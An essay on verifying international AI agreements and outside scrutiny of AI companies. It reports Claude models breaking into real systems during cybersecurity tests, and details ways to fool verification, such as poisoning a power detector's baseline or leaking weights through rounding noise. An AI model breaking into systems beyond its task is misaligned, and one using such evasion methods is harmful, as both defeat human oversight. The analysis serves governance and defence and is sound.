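Some technologies are easier to limit than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rated each on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is high, they also learn more about other military and civilian activities.

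| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since about 1970) | States avoid inspections or restrict them (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | Agreements nearly always fail (drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970) |

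Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so an inspector who sees everything in one learns little about the country's tanks or ships. Most states have therefore accepted inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

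The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much about other American activities in space.

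The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreement. Vaynman and Volpe disagree, pointing out that the missiles had changed too. By the late 1960s they sat in hardened silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft. Both explanations may be right. If the change in the missiles did help, governments could make an AI agreement easier by keeping dangerous projects visibly separate from ordinary ones, even without better monitoring equipment.

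Vaynman and Volpe judge that AI scores badly on both variables. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector might have to study its inner workings to find out which. Armed forces and companies are also likely to use AI for so many purposes that such an inspection would reveal a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to limit military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

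That conclusion goes beyond their data, which left out technologies that only improve other weapons. That is roughly how they describe AI. They also had in mind agreements that ban military uses and permit civilian ones. With a ceiling on the capability of all models, as in Plan A, inspectors would not have to distinguish military from civilian uses.

Such a ceiling would also block valuable civilian uses, however. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have made limits on land forces easier to check by banning all motorized vehicles, but that would have meant giving up cars and trucks. A ceiling on AI would similarly deprive medicine and industry of more capable models for as long as it lasted.

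Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict how states use AI instead of what AI they may possess. Inspectors would then need to see only the effects of an action, though this might not happen until after the damage was done. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit describes a rule of this kind, that humans always take part in military decisions made with AI. But someone who sees the effects of an airstrike cannot tell whether a person approved it, so checking compliance with even this rule may require access to military systems.

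### Superintelligence and secret projects

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they expect superintelligence to be easier to limit. At present, building it would need the very largest data centers, whose construction is visible by satellite. Monitoring them by satellite gives a rival no information it could not already get. No army or economy depends on superintelligence, because nobody has built it. On Vaynman and Volpe's two variables, it would resemble a long-range missile more than a drone.

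Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could protect most of the remaining secrets by keeping the chips that train the most advanced models away from those that run military AI. They also expect states to tolerate some leaks, since they consider a race so dangerous that avoiding it would be worth the loss.

The claim about distinguishability is open to doubt. A satellite can show that a country has an enormous data center but not whether the chips inside are training superintelligence, training the next commercial model or answering customers' questions. Barnett and Scher, who want a global halt to frontier development, concede that the same infrastructure has many harmless uses, which may be difficult to tell from dangerous ones. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

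The claim about integration holds only for superintelligence itself. Armies and companies may already be using models just short of it throughout their operations, and inspectors would have to examine those models to judge how close a country was to superintelligence. The case for a narrow agreement is therefore strongest if governments set the limit well before superintelligence and define it by something inspectors can measure from outside, such as the number of chips in one place.

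Even a well-chosen limit fails if each side suspects the other of running a hidden project, because inspections of known sites cannot rule one out. Barnett and Scher want governments to make early agreements against secrecy, possibly before they agree on any limits. They suggest tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centers in bunkers or submarines.

Records are most useful if they start before anyone has hidden anything. A country that starts tracking chips late has to account for those that have already disappeared, and its rival may never believe the explanation. Even Plan A treats the few chips it expects to miss as a threat that grows with time.

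These early measures still involve the tradeoff. A state might put a data center underground to protect it from missiles, so a ban on bunkers would leave it exposed to sabotage in order to reassure its rival. A register of chips would also be a list of targets. Including chips at military bases would show where the armed forces do their computing, but leaving them out would make those bases the obvious place to hide a project. Barnett and Scher recognize this last difficulty and leave open the research question of how governments could discourage one another from putting AI chips in sensitive military facilities.

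### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

Openness might also change how recklessly states behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The larger μ is, the more capability tends to matter compared with skimping on safety.

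If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes just enough risk that its closest rival gives up trying to overtake it. Its safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk. A team that knows only its own capability cannot react to a close rival, and it takes less risk the more capable it is.

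With two teams, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Importance of ability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Learning the rival's capability makes a disaster more likely when μ is 2. When μ is 1, it makes a disaster less likely between milder rivals and has no effect between bitter enemies. The teams are safest when they know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own, but this would be very hard for governments to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine trust and so prevent an agreement.

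Their result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which makes it worth accepting great danger for even a tiny advantage. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck. In their model, a state ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

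Openness then reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, but leads those that discover they are close to cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harmful effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In their main example, where enmity is strong, knowing each other's capabilities puts states in more danger than knowing only their own when *m* is above 6, and in less danger when it is below 6.

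They illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to its own 40, so better information might have prevented a race against an imaginary lead. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans learned that a close rival had got ahead, and they sped up a satellite program they had not been treating as urgent. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

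Decisiveness may rise as a race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required, and speed began to take priority over safety. If AI follows this pattern, the safest time for states to share information about their progress is while nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. That would give governments another reason to negotiate early, although neither model includes an agreement.

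An agreement can also restrict what inspectors report. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, a government needs to know that its rival's runs are small enough, but not how well the resulting models perform. But to enforce Plan A's ceiling on capability, inspectors have to find out how capable each country's best models are. As long as the ceiling holds, a country that finds its rival close behind cannot race ahead without breaking the agreement. If the agreement collapses, both countries will know exactly how close they are, and they would take the greatest risks in a decisive race when they know this.

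## Checking compliance without revealing secrets

An inspection reveals less if it is designed to answer a single question. The narrow inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked this way, and researchers are now trying to design similar ones for AI data centers.

### Telling missiles apart by their neutrons

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, a similar missile with a longer range. A factory at Votkinsk had made both. As The Moscow Times (2012) recounts, American inspectors had to be sure nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25. Taking the missiles apart would have settled this, but the SS-25 was the pride of the Soviet rocket forces.

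The SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, so the two missiles produced different neutron patterns outside their launch canisters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet Union agreed after long discussion to let inspectors measure these neutrons. Inspectors recorded benchmark measurements during a special inspection in the summer of 1989 and compared later missiles with them. They could tell the missiles apart by these patterns while learning little about how the warheads worked.

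An inspection can reveal even less if it only has to confirm that something is absent. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (UNIDIR, 2023) describes a field exercise by the United Nations' disarmament research institute in which inspectors measured radiation to confirm that objects were not nuclear. Inspectors might similarly confirm that a military building draws too little power to house a large AI cluster, without learning what it contains.

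Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that any trained expert can check, whereas no measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Most proposals for AI therefore check something simpler, which is what computations a data center has run. Better inspections would not show whether the permitted computations are safe.

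### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of the options. It covers large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. Each country would declare its data centers and their uses. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that there were no secret ones.

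A cheater will choose whichever check is easiest to get around. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of cheating in declared data centers but only 20% in secret ones. A sensible cheater would build a secret data center, so the agreement's real detection rate would be 20%.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What inspectors check | What they learn | What stays hidden | Ready now? | How it could fail |
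|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that chips make of their own work | Whether the work was as declared and met the rules | Weights, data and code | Partly, but current versions are probably hackable | A design flaw, or a back door planted by the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The traffic itself, which only secured computers analyze | No; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware | Traffic that avoids the taps, or encryption |
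| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, plus re-run samples of work | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Weights, data and code, if the re-runs are secure | No; only small tests | Secret work that fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | That a violation happened and where to look | Technical details outside an agreed scope | Yes | A few loyal accomplices |
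| Interviews | Whether staff's answers fit the declarations | Inconsistencies | Subjects outside the agreed questions | Yes | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages turn up | Potentially anything | Only what the other side manages to protect | Yes | Good counterintelligence |

The chip features could give the most complete view. Some chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, as the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. A developer could supply its model and an inspector a test, and the chip would release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving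 Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests on similar grounds that we may not have to choose between verifiability and privacy.

That is true only if the chips are secure. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips works better for checks on a single chip than on a whole frontier training run.

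Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that engineers can add to existing data centers and design purely for security. But the operator may suspect that the inspectors have hidden spying equipment in them, and the inspectors may suspect that the operator has tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet a shared, simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

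The layers that rely on people are the quickest to set up. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large secret project would normally have many potential informants. Informants could also report attempts to tamper with the technical layers. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over engineers' work.

### A power sensor put to the test

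A chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, and its power draw doesn't directly show how much it has computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden at a given power reading. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

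Kimpson tested a different use of the same signal, recording 23.4 hours of electric current with a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A detector learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and flagged anything unusual. It caught all 188 complete bursts of forbidden training that Kimpson hid among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, even though it had learned from no examples of such training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

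The probe never handles the model or its users' data. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless, so somebody still has to investigate.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chip. Kimpson mixed 18 five-second stretches of training in with the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have noticed nothing. Kimpson likens this to a known problem in warhead inspections, where checking a warhead against a reference is worthless unless the reference is genuine. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the detector with training as hard to spot as a cheat's would be. An easier test would have given false reassurance, because training that ran openly on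 the chip still set off the corrupted detector.

The experiment used one chip, a model that was tiny by frontier standards, and tricks that did not adapt to the detector. Small errors matter more at larger scales. If sensors could account for 95% of the activity in a data center with 200,000 chips, the other 5% would be equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough for a large-scale project under Baker and colleagues' definition.

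### One check from start to finish

Suppose a country declares that one of its data centers runs only a chatbot, and a rival wants to confirm this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Combined with the secured facility that Baker and colleagues propose, the gateway would let the rival check the declaration as follows.

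1. The gateway computes a hash of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint: any change to the data changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data. The inspectors receive the hashes and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator cannot substitute other data, because its hash would not match.
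3. The operator brings the data, the model and its settings to a separate facility. The inspectors supply and run the computers there, while the operator controls what leaves the building.
4. The computers re-run the model on the recorded requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones.
5. The inspectors leave with a pass or a fail.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one in a thousand, however many records there are. If the operator falsified only one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27%. Sampling therefore detects widespread cheating reliably but often misses rare cheating.

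The inspectors' equipment could leak secrets at the gateway by hiding messages in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose re-timing the signals with a device the operator controls. They also propose installing an optical splitter, a passive component that gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

The facility is more dangerous for the operator, which brings its model's weights there and puts them on computers that its rival supplied. Guards would have to block radio signals and search people on their way out. The results themselves reveal little, because 3,200 passes and fails contain at most 3,200 bits of information, whereas a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data would never leave the monitored site. The operator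 would not have to take its model anywhere, but the checking would have to happen there.

Chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences between the original and re-run answers. One of several ways an operator could cheat is to use those differences to smuggle out about 0.1 bits with each token (a word or part of a word). In a data center where 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

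Engineers can close most of this gap by making a model's answers exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large model, reportedly with little loss of speed. But every component must behave identically both times, and a software update can make the answers differ. Faked hardware failures are a much smaller problem, since an operator could send only about 1,000 bits a day through them.

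The gateway also detects only attempts to send results out, not secret computing inside the building. An operator could train a forbidden model, keep it inside and send out something short, such as the answer to a military question. Catching this would take sensors or taps among the chips. An operator could also bypass the gateway with a hidden radio.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they leave the facility and the data center's physical security to others.

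Operators may want parts of this system for their own reasons. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes re-running random samples of a model's answers to catch thieves who hide stolen weights in them. A company could install this for its own protection and inspectors could later build on it, so some of the same equipment could serve both security and transparency.

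### When an agreement limits research

These technical checks work best when the forbidden activity needs a lot of chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so a limit on chips alone would not stop AI from advancing. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on some of this research. The paper builds on a draft treaty against the premature development of superintelligence and leaves open which research to ban.

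Small experiments are the main difficulty. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

A cheater would still need a large cluster to find out which ideas work at scale, since many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors could also review the training code on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown before the ban. This would keep secret discoveries off the largest clusters, but cheaters could still use them on secret clusters.

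Scher lists 28 possible measures. Governments could look for secret projects with whistleblowers, spies, search warrants and sting operations. Known AI companies might have to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' computers, advance registration of research plans and AI systems that read all their code. On monitored chips, software would scan users' requests and models' answers for signs of forbidden research. Some of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, although none ever has.

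These measures intrude further than a gateway or a power sensor because inspectors have to examine the content of the research. A hash can help show that a cluster did what its owner declared, but nobody can tell whether code contains a new idea without understanding the code. A human reviewer who understands a rival's idea cannot forget it. Scher therefore favors automated reviewers that report only violations, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could wipe an AI auditor's memory. But the company would have to trust the automated reviewer with its research, and the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the reviewer and that it was not sabotaging the checks.

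Limiting how much information leaves the building also protects ideas less well than it protects weights. A dishonest inspector could design tests whose pass-or-fail results encode a secret, and 3,200 results could hold 400 characters of text. That is too little to steal a model but might be enough to describe a new training method.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do research before an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips, leaving fewer people who might reveal it. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A law would do little to stop a government from running its own secret project. Scher admits that many of the measures need more development and that governments could abuse some of them to suppress legitimate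 research or political opponents. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban.

### How much of the conflict remains

Governments could avoid part of the conflict now by setting up whistleblower programs, holding interviews limited to agreed questions, and declaring where their large data centers are without revealing what runs on them. The declarations would help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

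The equipment for checking what a declared data center runs will take time to develop. Plan A's estimate of one to two years is plausible for a first version, given how little Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost, but it looks optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a rival state's best hackers. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work, and they want leading security experts to attack the designs before anyone manufactures them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sensibly proposes that inspectors should be very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter, and that their equipment should not make the site less secure. Nobody has yet shown that a system meets this standard in a full-size data center.

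Even perfect monitoring equipment at declared sites would not detect secret ones, which governments can find only through informants, spying or intrusive searches. Those searches will have to become more intrusive as dangerous projects need fewer chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and use them for defense before they spread.

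## Security at AI companies and outside scrutiny

AI companies try to protect model weights, research methods and dangerous discoveries from theft by letting as few people as possible see them. But a company's own assurance is weak evidence that its models are safe, so public confidence depends on checks by outsiders. Unlike rival states, companies in one country mainly fear theft, and their government can in principle order them to give outsiders access. Security and scrutiny still conflict, because outsiders who see enough to check a safety claim will usually also see information worth stealing.

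Suppose a company's safety argument contains a serious mistake. Each outside reader has a 5% chance of noticing it and a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the confidential evidence, on purpose or through poor security. These invented numbers illustrate how the benefits and dangers of outside scrutiny grow at different rates.

| Outside readers | Chance that someone notices the mistake | Chance of a leak within a year |
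|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 26% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 63% |

Going from 6 readers to 60 makes it very likely that somebody finds the mistake. Another 140 readers barely raise that chance but make leaks more likely. The calculation assumes that readers are independent, but six colleagues with the same training may all miss the same thing. A company can therefore improve the chance that a small group finds the mistake by choosing readers from different organizations.

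### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed after seeing later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no.

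Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, argues that the company's models probably lack the ability to do great harm in secret and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is unlikely. It adds that if a model did turn out to be misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without an employee's access. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

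Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

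Even a careful reader with only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Outsiders now know METR's opinion, but without the examples they cannot tell whether METR gave them too much or too little weight. The quality of the monitoring will matter more as models improve, because limited capability will no longer protect anyone and monitoring is one of the things that would have to replace it.

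METR had far more information in November, when Anthropic shared the private report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

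*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

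Outside reviews do not always involve this much redaction. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The speed of Anthropic's research may be harder to discuss openly because it interests competitors as well as safety researchers.

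### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Amodei's September plan would place evaluators inside each frontier company to check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since outsiders could otherwise see only what a company chose to release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a possible American law.

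Anthropic gave outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

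The evaluators work for METR, which publishes its own findings. Under the terms that Syzov quotes, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These limits matter because, for the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and its redactions removed most of the best evidence.

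Preparing for outside scrutiny can help a company find its own mistakes before outsiders have read anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff, while gathering material for METR, found transcripts that the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company might have noticed the omission anyway, but it had not done so before publishing its results.

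### Capture and leaks

Both Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot remove examiners whose findings it dislikes.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

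The point about authority is correct for any voluntary arrangement, and a law like the one Amodei proposes could fix it by requiring companies to admit evaluators. Social ties are harder for a law to remove, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know each other. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that it hasn't become lenient. But capture could also affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and published reviews cannot show that. Evaluators from a different background might notice what METR overlooks. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though this helps only if more than one evaluator examines the same claim. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging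 Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers also got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' software.

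Letting six outside evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment probably adds little to the security risk that its employees already create. The risk grows if evaluators copy evidence to their organization's computers, or if every frontier company admits the same evaluator, which would then hold secrets from all of them. That evaluator could be a better target for thieves than any one company.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

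Some discoveries are dangerous enough that companies and governments may want to restrict the research itself. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the flaws to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they found the flaws.

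The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to the news aggregator Digg. The joint statement announced no pause and defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it could have more than one reason for wanting few people to know about a flaw.

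Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, supports careful disclosure of discoveries, especially when people need time to assess and repair a flaw, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cipher because many experts have publicly tried to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate researchers doesn't stop an adversary from finding the same flaw. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

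Goldwasser's argument is strongest if other developers are close behind. If a rival could find the same flaw within months, a pause would deprive defenders of most of their warning. If American companies were several years ahead, defenders would lose less by waiting, and a pause would leave fewer secrets for thieves to steal. Even then, somebody who isn't looking for flaws cannot tell people which systems to replace first. The joint statement supports her argument, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

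Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic withheld only results that somebody might exploit, as one would expect if it was trying to prevent harm.

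While the flaws remain secret, people can still protect themselves by switching to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and rests on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years but now aim to do so by mid-2027.

The secrecy about the encryption flaws caused confusion. A joint notice from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Because nobody named an affected algorithm, the owner of an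 ordinary website or a bitcoin wallet could not tell how worried to be.

### Which secrets protect the public

The US government has also kept quiet about its arrangements for testing AI. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about this framework. That secrecy may matter more if officials use the framework to decide which models reach the public.

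The administration has some reason for secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. But officials could keep the questions secret and still say which kinds of danger they test for, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a released model did well or whether officials treat all companies alike.

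| Secret | Harm that publication might do | What the secrecy might hide |
|---|---|---|
| How to exploit the cryptographic flaws | Attacks on systems that have not switched | Exaggerated claims, unless independent experts can check them |
| When the companies found the flaws | Clues about how capable their unreleased models are | How long companies and officials waited before warning people |
| Evidence about Anthropic's research speed | Faster progress by competitors | How close the company is to its own warning threshold |
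| Examples bearing on Anthropic's monitoring | Ideas for evading it | Weaknesses in a safeguard the company relies on |
| Rules of the US testing framework | Models trained to pass the tests | Weak tests or unequal treatment |

Most of these secrets could protect both the public and the institution that keeps them. If competitors copied Anthropic's methods, for example, the race might speed up, which would be bad for safety, and Anthropic would lose business. It is therefore hard to infer Anthropic's motive from the redaction alone, but easier to judge whether the company could have published something less revealing. It could have told the public that its research speedup was roughly twofold, as METR suggested, without explaining the methods behind it.

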